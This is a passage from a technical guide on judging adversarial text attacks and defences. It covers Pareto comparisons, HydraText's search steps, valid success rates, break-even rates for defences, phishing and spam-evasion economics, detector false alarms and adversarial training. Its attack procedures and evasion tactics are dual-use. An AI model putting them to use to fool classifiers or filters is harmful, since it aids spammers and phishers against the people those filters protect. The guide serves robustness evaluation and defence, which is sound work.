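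The reversal may be weaker on tasks other than fact-checking, which the organisers chose for the human check because it is the hardest task for automatic measures. In a long news article, for example, one wrong word seldom changes the overall message. The judges, half of them competitors, agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The test also favours look-alike characters, because readers hardly notice them. A filter that first converts these characters to ordinary letters would undo most of SINAI's changes.

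### A Pareto front

One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the attacks that no other attack dominates. In one of *PivotAttack*'s tests on MR film reviews, PivotAttack succeeded on 51.5% of texts and changed 6.0% of the words. LimeAttack succeeded on 48.8% and changed 5.1%, and TextHacker succeeded on 48.6% and changed 6.1%. PivotAttack and LimeAttack both dominate TextHacker, but neither dominates the other, so both are on the front. The choice between them depends on whether raising the success rate by 2.7 percentage points justifies raising the share of words changed by 0.9 points.

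This method needs no exchange rate, but the result depends on which measures are used. In the competition's fact-checking test, TextTrojaners dominates every other team except SINAI on BODEGA's three factors. If the two measures are decisions changed and meaning kept as judged by people, the front consists of TurQUaz, MMU_NLP and SINAI, and TextTrojaners comes last. Adding measures tends to enlarge the front, because an attack that is the best on any one measure stays on it. Small differences between attacks may be due to chance, so a tester shouldn't discard an attack that trails by a fraction of a point.

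An attack can use the same idea while it searches for an adversarial example. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced HydraText, which treats fooling the victim model and changing few words as separate objectives for each text.

1. Put the original text in a pool.
2. Pick a text from the pool at random and make three variants of it. One replaces an additional word, one restores an original word, and one exchanges a substitute for a different one.
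3. Query the victim with each variant. Discard it if a text already in the pool dominates it, meaning that the other text lowers the victim's confidence at least as much with no more changed words and is better on one of the two. If they tie on both, the text with the higher USE similarity wins.
4. Add any variant that survives and remove the texts in the pool that it matches or beats.
5. Stop after 2,000 rounds, or earlier if the attack has tried every one-word change to the text that best fools the victim.

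All texts that flip the label get the same top score for fooling the victim, so the one with the fewest changes dominates the rest. The pool therefore holds at most one successful text, which the attack returns. The unsuccessful texts in the pool have fewer changes and serve as starting points for better solutions. A second version uses only the victim's predicted label. Because the label does not show which unsuccessful texts are closer to flipping it, this version tries random substitutions until one succeeds.

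HydraText avoids weights by giving the number of changed words strict priority over similarity. It replaces a successful text that has three changed words with one that has two, even if the three are perfect synonyms and the two are not. This is questionable because, in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the correct label.

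Liu and colleagues tested HydraText on five datasets with three victim models each, using texts of 10 to 100 words. They counted an attack as failed if it changed more than 25% of the words. The table shows the attacks on BERT with MR film reviews. GA is Alzantot's genetic attack.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | USE similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HydraText | 86.1% | 10.8% | 0.702 | 272 |
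| PSO | 84.6% | 11.2% | 0.615 | 502 |
| TextFooler | 78.6% | 14.7% | 0.597 | 128 |
| GA | 57.3% | 11.3% | 0.575 | 795 |
| PWWS | 44.5% | 11.2% | 0.609 | 36 |

HydraText dominates the other four attacks on success rate, words changed and similarity. When the number of queries is included, TextFooler and PWWS are also on the Pareto front because they need far fewer queries than HydraText. PSO is the fairest comparison, since it and HydraText both draw their substitute words from HowNet.

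HydraText had the highest success rate in 9 of the 15 combinations of dataset and victim. Liu and colleagues say that it also changed fewer words and kept the text more similar to the original than every other attack in all 15, but against one victim on MR reviews, GA changed 11.2% of the words and HydraText 11.3%. HydraText's lead on these two measures is partly due to its design, because it optimises both directly. It also usually had lower perplexity than the other attacks, although it does not optimise perplexity.

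Five film fans labelled examples from the attacks on BERT and rated how human they looked, from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (written by a person). They gave the original label to 77.8% of HydraText's texts and 66.7% of PSO's, and the average ratings were 3.59 and 3.18. Liu and colleagues report a sample of 400, but both percentages are rounded multiples of 1/27. If each attack had only 27 texts, the raters gave the original label to just three more of HydraText's texts than PSO's.

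### Count only texts that people accept

The last column of the competition table is in effect a valid success rate, where an attack counts as valid if it keeps the text's meaning. The figures for success and kept meaning come from the same victim and dataset. MMU_NLP ranks first on this measure at 65%, although four other teams had higher BODEGA scores.

Most published results don't allow such a clean calculation, and combining figures from different studies gives only a rough answer. TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of MR reviews in Morris and colleagues' tests. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews and did not suspect 38.5% of them. That gives

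86.6% × 85.9% = 74% successful with the correct label

74% × 38.5% = 29% that also escape suspicion

The two studies used different victim models, and the survey mixed three datasets and included many heavily altered reviews. Calculating the 29% also meant assuming that mislabeling a text and suspecting it are independent. If the same unclear texts cause both problems, more texts pass both checks. Without the independence assumption, the survey's figures would allow anything from 21% to 33%.

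Unaltered reviews are also mislabelled (11.2%) and suspected (21.4%). Deducting only the excess over these rates makes a larger difference, giving 86.6% × 97.1% × 59.9%, or 50%. The suspicion factor can be left out if the attacker doesn't need readers to trust the text.

An automatic check can replace the readers if it is good enough. *AtomEval* (2026) tests rewritten claims against fact-checking models and counts a success only if the rewrite also passes an automatic validity check. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 that left out part of the claim changed a Gemma model's answer 41.1% of the time, but only 2.1% were valid successes. In another test, with BERT as the victim, rewrites by the smaller Mistral-7B model succeeded 90.0% of the time before the check and 15.1% after it. GPT-4.1 had a lower success rate before the check but reached 51.7% after it. If the check is reliable, a tester who looked only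 at raw success would have chosen the wrong model.

### Attacks that look cleaner because they give up

*Q-FAKER* states that it averages text quality over successful attacks only. This favours attacks that fail on hard texts, because those texts usually need more damage before the victim model makes a mistake, and leaving them out raises the average.

Suppose a test has 50 easy texts and 50 hard ones. Attack A fools the victim model on all the easy texts, with an average similarity of 0.95, and on none of the hard ones. Attack B also succeeds on all the easy texts, with an average similarity of 0.96, and on 40 of the hard ones, with an average of 0.75. Attack B's average over its 90 successes is (50 × 0.96 + 40 × 0.75)/90 = 0.87. Attack A therefore appears to produce better text, even though Attack B does better on both groups.

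BeamAttack's results fit this pattern. Without a query limit, it changed BERT's decision on all the fact-checking texts, with an average semantic similarity of 0.83. When Przybyła and colleagues limited it to 50 queries for their comparison with TREPAT, it succeeded on only 10% of the texts, but similarity rose to 0.90. On rumours, success fell from 80% to 4% and similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.88. Similarity probably rose because the limited version succeeded only on texts that needed very little change. The limited version also used a narrower search, but that is unlikely to have made it better at preserving meaning.

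BODEGA's overall score counts each failure as 0, so an attack can't raise it by giving up on difficult texts. Giving up can raise the separate semantic and character scores, because they cover only texts where the attack changed the classifier's decision. Human ratings have the same problem when readers see only successful attacks.

The simplest remedy is to compare quality only on the texts where every attack succeeded, and to state how many there are. In the invented example, the scores are then 0.95 and 0.96. *LBA* similarly uses the same 50 original texts for each of five attacks in its human check, and ten volunteers label the altered versions. If all the attacks succeed together on only a few texts, the comparison covers only those that are easiest to attack.

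Another remedy is to measure the share of *all* attacked texts on which the attack succeeds with at least a minimum quality, using several minimums. If the similarities within each group are close to their averages, both attacks in the example have 50 successes at a minimum of 0.9. At 0.7, the cautious attack still has 50 and the persistent one has 90. Lowering the minimum never reduces this share, and an attack cannot raise its share by giving up.

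Exclusions can distort the success rate too. *PivotAttack* leaves out texts that a language model refused to answer. That is reasonable if the refusal has nothing to do with the attack. But if one victim refuses many of the hateful posts in a test and another refuses none, their success rates are measured on different sets of texts.

### What to report

A fair comparison should report at least the following for each attack.

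| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Test conditions | victim model and version, dataset, text lengths, and accuracy before the attack |
| Texts attacked | the number, with every exclusion and its reason, such as an original misclassification or a refusal |
| Rules | source of substitutes, constraints, cap on changes and query limit, with any differences between attacks |
| Success | success rate with its margin of error, and after-attack accuracy |
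| Cost | queries per text, separately for successes and failures |
| Amount changed | median and 90th percentile of the perturbation rate, by text length |
| Automatic quality | each measure separately, on the texts that every attack fooled, with the number of those texts |
| Label | share of altered texts and of originals that people label correctly |
| Valid success | success rate × share of a random sample of successes that keep the correct label |
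| Suspicion | share of altered texts and of originals that people suspect, if the attacker needs their trust |

A tester who also wants a single score can calculate it from these figures, but should choose the weights before seeing the results.

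## Estimate how many documents will be manipulated and what follows

A robustness test usually produces two figures. Clean accuracy applies to a site where nobody manipulates anything, and after-attack accuracy applies to one where every incoming document is an attack. In a passage of Gilmer and colleagues' paper that sets out his own view, Ian Goodfellow writes that in most cases the first assumption is unrealistically optimistic and the second unrealistically pessimistic. Samsinger and colleagues combine the two figures into a correct classification rate:

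correct classification rate = (1 − r) × clean accuracy + r × after-attack accuracy

Here r is the manipulation rate. In the opening example, where 5% of reviews came from an attacker, the overall accuracy of 86.4% is a correct classification rate.

The share of documents that are manipulated matters because defences tend to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training, which trains a model on altered examples, cut one image classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. A site that receives few attacks may therefore do better without the defence.

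### When a defence starts to pay

A defence that loses L points of clean accuracy and gains G points of after-attack accuracy costs the site (1 − r) × L on ordinary documents and earns it r × G on manipulated ones. The cost and the gain are equal when

r = L / (L + G)

Above this break-even rate, the defended model gets more documents right. Below it, the undefended one does.

For the image classifier above, Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even at about 17%. Since the defence lost 7.9 points, that implies a gain of about 39 points under attack. The figure comes from small photographs with altered pixels, so it can't be used to estimate the break-even for a text classifier. The break-even also varies among image models. In another set, the undefended model was best up to about 10%, one setting of the defence was best from there to about 30%, and a different setting was best beyond that.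 No other setting was best at any attack rate.

A cruder calculation gives a lower limit on the break-even manipulation rate. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, assume that every attack fools the undefended model and that the defended model is as accurate on manipulated inputs as on ordinary ones. The break-even rate is then the lost clean accuracy divided by the undefended model's clean accuracy. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the defended version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. These assumptions are the most favourable to the defence, so they give the lowest possible break-even rate for a given loss of clean accuracy. Before running any attacks, a tester can calculate that a defence that lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 88% can't improve overall accuracy if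 fewer than 2.2% of inputs are manipulated.

### Two quality limits, two answers

In an invented example, an undefended classifier is right on 90% of ordinary reviews and a defended one on 88%. With loose quality limits, an attack succeeds on 80% of the reviews the undefended model gets right and 50% of those the defended model gets right, so accuracy under attack is 18% and 44%. The defence therefore loses 2 points on ordinary reviews and gains 26 on attacked ones, and it breaks even when 2/28, or about 7%, of reviews are attacked.

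A second tester runs the same attack with strict limits on meaning and grammar. The success rate falls to 10% without the defence and 5% with it, and the after-attack accuracies are 81% and 83.6%. The defence halves the success rate, a larger relative cut than in the first test, but it raises after-attack accuracy by only 2.6 points. It therefore breaks even when 2/4.6, or 43%, of documents are manipulated.

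| Manipulation rate | Loose limits: undefended | Loose limits: defended | Strict limits: undefended | Strict limits: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.3% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| 5% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
| 20% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 66.0% | 85.5% | 85.8% |

At 1% and 5%, both testers would leave the model undefended. At 20%, the first would install the defence and the second would not, although their models, attack and traffic are the same.

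The strict limits keep garbled text out of the test, but attackers can still send it. Which result to use therefore depends on whether garbled text would work for the attacker. Hateful posts still hurt when they are misspelled, so the 7% is more accurate for them. For phishing, where the reader has to trust the message, the break-even is probably nearer to 43%.

Checking validity also changes the break-even. If people find that the original label is no longer correct for 30% of the successes under the loose limits, the tester should stop counting those as errors. The success rates then fall to 56% and 35%, the after-attack accuracies rise to 39.6% and 57.2%, and the break-even rises from 7% to 10%.

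With three or more models to choose from, a compromise can be useless. For example, a lighter defence with 89% clean accuracy and 25% after the attack would be on the Pareto front, because neither of the other two models dominates it. But the undefended model beats it at every manipulation rate below 12.5%, and the stronger defence beats it at every rate above 5%, so it is never the best choice. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot of image classifiers with the same pattern. One defended model becomes worth using at a manipulation rate of 7.1% (the similarity to the invented figure is a coincidence), while another, with better clean accuracy, is never the best choice.

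### Errors with different costs

The break-even formula treats all errors as equally bad, a simplification that Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge. If an extra error on an ordinary document costs w and an error on a manipulated one costs k, the break-even becomes

r = wL / (wL + kG)

Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model should have refused. An ordinary borrower may repay it voluntarily or under legal pressure, while a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate. The costs could differ by orders of magnitude. If a mistake caused by an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even in the text example falls from 7% to 0.8% under the loose limits, and from 43% to 7% under the strict ones.

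Leaving the model alone can also be better when the errors a defence adds do more harm than the errors it prevents. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email to a spam filter is worse than receiving one more advertisement. If all the ordinary errors that the defence adds are lost emails, and each is five times as bad as a spam message getting through, the break-even under the loose limits rises to 28%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable when attacks are very rare and errors on them do little harm.

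The defence also costs money. Raff and colleagues cite estimates that training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. At a 20% manipulation rate with loose limits, the defence in the example prevents 36 errors per 1,000 reviews. If each error costs the site ten cents, the defence is worth at most $3.60 per 1,000 reviews.

### What an attack earns

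The manipulation rate depends on whether attacking is worth someone's while. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, an attacker pays a cost C for each attempt, gains V if it succeeds and loses F if it fails. With a success rate s, the average payoff is s × V − (1 − s) × F − C, which is positive when

s > (C + F) / (V + F)

Samsinger and colleagues argue that failed attempts usually go unpunished and that an attempt requires few resources compared with the reward. The threshold is then close to zero, so a rational attacker will manipulate every document it can. In that case, the number of documents attackers can send limits the manipulation rate, and neither side knows that number exactly.

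When a person has to act on the text, poor wording reduces V and can raise the threshold considerably. In a hypothetical phishing campaign, each message costs one cent to prepare and send, and the attacker faces no penalty if the filter stops it. A fluent message that reaches an inbox earns 20 cents on average, because one recipient in 500 loses $100. An awkward version fools only one in 5,000 and earns 2 cents. To make a profit, the fluent message has to get past the filter more than 5% of the time, and the awkward one more than 50%.

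With the success rates from the text example, the awkward attack gets past the undefended model 80% of the time and earns 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6 cents per message. The fluent attack succeeds only 10% of the time but earns 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 cent per message, so a phisher would choose it despite its lower success rate. Someone posting abuse would choose the awkward attack because they lose little through bad wording.

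In this example, the two attacks have success rates of 50% and 5% against the defended model, and at those rates the attacker earns nothing from either. If the attacker then gives up, the site gains more than the break-even formula implies. With 20% of documents manipulated under the loose limits, the defence raises accuracy from 75.6% to 79.2% if the attacks continue, but to 88% if they stop.

This could start a cycle in which the site drops a defence it no longer seems to need and the attackers return. Samsinger and colleagues calculate the point at which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. At this point, the attacker keeps manipulation exactly at the break-even rate, so the defender has no reason to prefer either model. The researchers doubt that this balance matters much in practice, since a small change by either side upsets it.

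A site can also make attacks unprofitable without changing the model. If the site bans an account for every blocked message and a replacement account costs ten cents, both phishing attacks lose money even against the undefended model. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a payment card or an access key at sign-up, which raises the cost of each attempt, and retraining the model every few months, which limits how long a successful attack keeps working.

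Preparation costs have the same effect. Samsinger and colleagues assume that the attacker pays them whether or not any attack follows, but someone deciding whether to begin has to earn them back. At a profit of one cent per message, recovering $500 takes 50,000 messages, which favours cheap methods. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, concludes that cheap attacks can be worthwhile even though researchers had dismissed them as irrelevant in practice. One such attack prepares altered inputs on a different model with only a few rounds of optimisation. The paper also finds that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its systems. For testing, however, Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, because such knowledge rarely stays secret.

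### Attackers choose their documents

An attack success rate is an average over texts that the tester picked, usually at random. Real attackers, however, alter only the kind of document they want the model to misjudge.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a spam filter that classified 98.75% of 558 text messages correctly. Only 71 of the messages were spam, and the filter caught 66 of them, or 93%, which is the figure that matters to a spammer. Spammers don't manipulate legitimate messages, so the manipulation rate in such traffic can't exceed the share of spam, about 13%. If the break-even rate is 43%, the defence could never do more good than harm, and if it is 7%, more than half of the spam would have to be manipulated before the defence broke even. For traffic like this, a tester should calculate accuracy separately for legitimate messages, ordinary spam and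 manipulated spam, and weight each by its share.

Hummel and colleagues also made a few mild changes to some spam messages, such as writing "netw0rk" for "network", and none of the messages got through. An attacker who failed this way would try something else, since a spammer with ten versions of an advertisement needs only one that works.

The table shows how this affects the text example. The attacker alters several texts, tests them in advance and sends one that fools the model, if any does. Each text has the same independent chance of failing to fool it. The percentages are the accuracies of the undefended and defended models after the attack.

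| Texts to choose from | Loose limits | Break-even | Strict limits | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% / 44% | 7% | 81% / 83.6% | 43% |
| 3 | 0.6% / 8.5% | 20% | 53% / 58% | 27% |
| 10 | 0% / 0.03% | 99% | 12% / 17% | 31% |

The undefended model withstands 81% of attackers who have one text, but only 12% of those who can choose from ten. The break-even point can rise or fall. With loose limits on the attack, the defence soon becomes almost worthless, because an attacker with ten texts nearly always finds one that defeats either model.

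An attacker who wants to test texts in advance needs a system to test them on. Raff and colleagues describe a case in which someone built a copy of a commercial spam filter from data that the filter added to emails, then used the copy to prepare messages that fooled the original. The filter was only one part of the company's detection system, so fooling it did not guarantee delivery. If the attacker has to test on the site itself, each failed attempt is also an incoming document that counts towards the manipulation rate, and the ordinary average applies again.

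The test set attack, which uses unaltered texts, needs ten attempts on average when clean accuracy is 90% and about eight when it is 88%. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a defence makes this attack easier if it lowers clean accuracy.

The independence assumed in the table is unrealistic because some texts are easier to attack than others. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales measure a text's attackability by the smallest change that makes a given model err, using the attack's measure of distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity of the embeddings. For TextFooler, they call a text attackable if a distance below 0.15 is enough and robust if the attack needs more than 0.35.

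An attacker could save effort by predicting which texts are attackable. Raina and Gales trained small neural networks to do this using three models' internal representations of film reviews, then predicted which reviews would be attackable on a fourth model. The predictions scored 0.46 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Choosing the reviews on which models were least confident scored 0.24.

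The predictions did not carry over to another attack, BAE. On film reviews, the neural networks and the confidence methods all scored 0.555 for BAE, as they would if none could do better than labelling every review attackable. The rankings of the texts also differed greatly between the two attacks, with rank correlations below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order. Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' different rules about which changes are allowed.

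A robustness test with one attack can miss many vulnerable texts. Across four victim models, single attacks fooled the model on 61% to 85% of the film reviews it had classified correctly, while at least one of four attacks succeeded on 96% to 98% of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each example by the attack that does best on it, which here gives the 96% to 98% range.

Yet some reviews seem to be hard for every attack. All four attacks failed on 1.9% to 3.9% of the reviews, depending on the victim model, compared with the 0.3% to 0.7% expected if they had failed independently. The attacks ran with their default limits, so human readers would reject an unknown share of the successes.

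Theory also predicts that attackers will be selective. In the model analysed in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the attacker's best strategy is to imitate only the forms of normal behaviour that bring the highest payoff. The defender's best response is to vary the classification threshold at random, so that the attacker can't be sure what will pass.

### When most alarms are false

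Instead of changing the classifier, a site can add a detector that flags manipulated documents. Its usefulness depends even more on the manipulation rate. If the detector catches a share d of manipulated documents and wrongly flags a share f of ordinary ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is

r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

If a detector catches 90% of manipulated documents and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, 95% of its alarms are correct on a test set with equal numbers of each. On a site where 1% of 10,000 documents are manipulated, the same detector catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. If 20% are manipulated, it catches 1,800 of 2,000 and wrongly flags 400 of 8,000, so 82% of its alarms are correct.

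The harm from false alarms depends on how the site handles flagged documents. A moderator can read 585 flagged documents to find the 90 manipulated ones. If the site blocks all 585 automatically, it loses 495 ordinary documents to stop 90 manipulated ones, and the classifier would have judged some of those 90 correctly anyway.

The break-even formula also applies to automatic blocking. With the undefended classifier from the text example, blocking 5% of ordinary documents lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 85.5% if every blocked document counts as an error. Under the loose limits, after-attack accuracy rises from 18% to 91.8%, because the detector stops 90% of the attacks and the classifier is right on 18% of the rest. Blocking therefore raises overall accuracy when more than 5.7% of documents are manipulated.

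When manipulation is less common, a detector that flags fewer documents may be better. If 1% of documents were manipulated, and a detector caught 60% of them but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of ordinary ones, 55% of its alarms would be correct. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to publish the whole curve of such trade-offs, so that a site can choose the point that suits its traffic.

All these calculations assume that the detector catches 90% of the attacks it actually faces. The word-frequency detector that Chen and colleagues tested caught only 1.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples. If 20% of documents were manipulated, a detector that caught 1.4% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary documents would be right in fewer than 7% of its alarms.

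### Estimate the rate from a site's own traffic

The manipulation rates in this literature are mostly assumptions. Samsinger and colleagues write that a realistic rate could be as low as 1%, but they use 45% in one illustration and call it very high. Raff and colleagues also use 1% as a hypothetical rate. None of these figures comes from counting manipulated documents, and a rate measured on one site would not necessarily apply to another.

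Raff and colleagues recommend regular audits in which people carefully label a random sample of documents and compare their labels with the model's. Rearranging the formula for the correct classification rate turns the result into an estimate:

r = (clean accuracy − audited accuracy) / (clean accuracy − after-attack accuracy)

If the undefended model in the text example is right on 86.4% of 1,000 audited reviews, the estimated manipulation rate under the loose limits is (90 − 86.4)/(90 − 18), or 5%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The estimate depends on the after-attack accuracy, and using the strict figure of 81% instead of 18% would raise it to 40%. Accuracy can also fall because customers have started writing about new products, so the auditors should look at the errors before blaming them on attackers.

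Asking auditors which documents look manipulated is an unreliable way to estimate how many are. Readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suspected 60.3% of altered reviews and 21.4% of unaltered ones. At those rates, auditors would flag 21.4% of documents on a site with no manipulation and 21.8% on a site where 1% are manipulated. The tester can correct for this by subtracting 21.4 percentage points from the flagged share and dividing by 0.389, the difference between the two rates, but the corrected estimate for 1,000 documents has a margin of error of about 7 points. Stronger evidence of manipulation includes invisible characters, many near-identical messages and accounts that submit one variation after another.

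If auditors can reliably recognise manipulated documents, a small sample may be enough. If they find none among n randomly chosen documents, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 7% takes about 42 documents, and ruling out one above 1% takes 300. Sites should repeat the audit because attacks can start suddenly. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies block easier kinds of attack.

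The estimate only has to be precise enough to show whether the site's share of manipulated documents is above or below the break-even. A range of 2% to 12% is precise enough if the break-even is 43%, because the whole range is below it. If the break-even is 7%, the defence in the text example would lose about 1.4 points of accuracy at 2% and gain about 1.4 at 12%, so a larger audit would be worthwhile.

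## Choose how many manipulated texts to train on

In the simplest form of adversarial training, a developer runs an attack on the training texts, keeps the altered versions that fool the model, gives each one the label of its original, and retrains the model on the old and new texts. The developer chooses what share of the training set is altered, and this share is separate from the manipulation rate. For example, a model trained on 20% altered texts may run on a site where attackers alter only 1% of documents.

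Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways to train on altered texts in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Adversarial retraining adds one fixed batch of altered texts. Adversarial fine-tuning trains first on the originals and then only on altered texts. The third version keeps generating new altered texts as the model changes, which takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training.

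### When the old label is wrong

Jin and colleagues describe how altering a sentence can change the correct label when a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A kid with red hat is running" implies "a kid is running". If an attack changes the second sentence to "a girl is running", it no longer follows. Training on this pair with its old label teaches the model to infer that a running kid is a girl.

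Film reviews have the same problem. In one example published by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", but the training set would still label the review as positive.

### Many poor examples or a few good ones

Morris and colleagues compared training on many altered texts with training on fewer, better ones. They attacked all 9,595 training reviews in the MR film-review dataset. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, while TFAdjusted, its strict version, produced 825. The team added each set to a copy of the original training data and fine-tuned BERT for ten epochs (passes through the data). They trained five models on each version of the data, using a different random starting point for each model.

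Training on TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test reviews, while training on TFAdjusted's slightly raised it. The team then ran both attacks on the retrained models, using 1,000 test reviews. Neither set of examples had changed robustness significantly.

Wrong labels could explain the lower accuracy. When Jin and colleagues had people label film reviews before and after TextFooler altered them, the labels agreed 92% of the time. If the other 8% are errors, about 590 of the 7,382 examples had the wrong label. But the experiment can't show whether the quality or the number of altered texts lowered accuracy, because they made up 43% of one training set and 8% of the other. Training on 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have shown which mattered.

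Jin and colleagues had earlier reported that training on TextFooler's examples made BERT harder to attack. Its after-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on the sentence pairs in SNLI. TextFooler also had to change more words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR. But the retrained model was still easy to fool. If its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 86%, the attack succeeded on 78% of the reviews the model had classified correctly.

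Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin's team may have trained only one model on each training set and happened to get a more robust one. In tests by Morris and colleagues, robustness varied considerably with the starting point and the epoch. Their explanation is a guess, but Jin and colleagues call their experiment preliminary, and Alzantot and colleagues had also found no effect from adversarial training. A seven-point gain would be convincing only if it appeared across several training runs.

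Other studies suggest that adding more examples can stop helping. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), a generator learned from adversarial examples written by people, and a classifier trained on the generator's output. Robustness improved up to 50 generated examples per human-written one, then declined. Even at 50, the best version of the classifier had usually seen only about 30% of the generated examples, or roughly 15 per human-written one. The paper suggests that generating more examples may add label errors and that the classifier may adapt too closely to the generator's output. *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (2021) concludes that the quality of an attack matters more than the number of texts it alters.

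### Training on misspellings to resist synonyms

Synonym attacks take about four to five times as long per text as misspelling attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on misspelled texts protects a model against synonym attacks. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one epoch on original texts and four on altered ones. To alter the texts, they used either DeepWordBug, which misspells words and which they call unrealistic, or TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms and which they call realistic.

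The table shows how often two synonym attacks succeeded after each kind of training. Each success rate is 100% minus the figure the paper gives, which is the share of altered texts that the model still classified correctly. Judging by the fractions, that share covers only texts the model classified correctly before the attack, so the subtraction gives the success rate.

| Dataset | Altered texts in training | Accuracy on ordinary texts | TextFooler's success | PWWS's success |
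|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | none | 83.7% | 94.5% | 87.8% |
| | misspellings | 83.4% | 90.7% | 80.4% |
| | synonyms | 80.5% | 82.3% | 72.5% |
| Offensive tweets | none | 81.0% | 88.4% | 81.5% |
| | misspellings | 77.1% | 80.8% | 72.0% |
| | synonyms | 78.5% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| AG News | none | 89.6% | 83.9% | 67.6% |
| | misspellings | 89.8% | 82.7% | 60.1% |
| | synonyms | 89.9% | 73.9% | 54.3% |

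Training on misspellings helped a little on every dataset, but training on TextFooler's synonyms helped more, including against PWWS, an attack not used in training. This was still true when the misspelling training was extended from 5 to 20 epochs, with new examples in each. The misspelled texts lay close together in the model's internal representation, while TextFooler's were more spread out, so more misspellings probably added little new information.

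Training on misspellings lowered ordinary accuracy on the tweets by 3.9 points, although Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect negligible. If the attacker uses TextFooler, that training improves overall accuracy only when more than about 42% of tweets are manipulated, compared with about 9% for training on synonym replacements.

The terms "realistic" and "unrealistic" are also questionable. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat synonym attacks as realistic because Morris and colleagues say they are meant to satisfy all four kinds of constraint. But TextFooler often fails to satisfy those constraints, and misspelled abuse is realistic too. The experiment measured robustness only against TextFooler and PWWS, so it doesn't show which training would best protect a moderation system against misspellings.

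The study also covers two tasks that don't involve text, with opposite results. For detecting network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), training on unrealistic examples protected completely against the realistic attack tested. For detecting malware, training on unrealistic examples left accuracy under attack between 75% and 77%, about the same as without that training, while training on realistic examples raised accuracy from 76% to 95%.

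### Training on several attacks

Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, trained Bangla sentiment classifiers on three sets of altered texts: machine paraphrases, texts translated into English and back, and a mix of examples from all the attack families. The table shows how often each attack still succeeded, averaged over five models and four datasets.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
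|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

The combined set was best or tied for best against every attack, but it never beat the better of the other two by more than 3.1 points. Each result comes from a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance. Training on back-translations protected better against paraphrases than training on paraphrases did. The choice of model mattered more, as BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against the most robust of the five models and 64.2% against the least robust.

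The table can't show how much adversarial training helped, because Ahmed and colleagues had not yet tested the same models without it. They also didn't have people check whether the altered texts kept their meaning or label, and one of the successful paraphrases they print changed the meaning. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may therefore be invalid, and the training data could contain the same errors.

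Li and colleagues instead generate a new altered version of each machine-written text as their detector learns, so the attack adapts to the detector. Across 16 attacks, the average success rate against their detector was 5.5%, compared with 45.2% against an undefended detector and 15.7% against the best method that used a fixed set of altered texts. But generating new examples during training doesn't guarantee this result. Two other methods, which alter texts' embeddings during training, left the average at 42.9% and 48.3%.

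The strength of the attack used in training also mattered. When Li and colleagues allowed that attack more queries, the success rate of a separate paraphrasing attack fell from 10.8% to 3.5%. Their own attack still succeeded 46.1% of the time against the finished detector, down from 96.6%.

### What happens as the altered share grows

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested training sets with five different shares of altered examples. The task was to answer questions about a paragraph, and the altered paragraphs contained an extra sentence meant to suggest a wrong answer. The table gives the share of questions that a small, 14-million-parameter model answered exactly right.

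| Altered share of training set | Original paragraphs | Paragraphs with a misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
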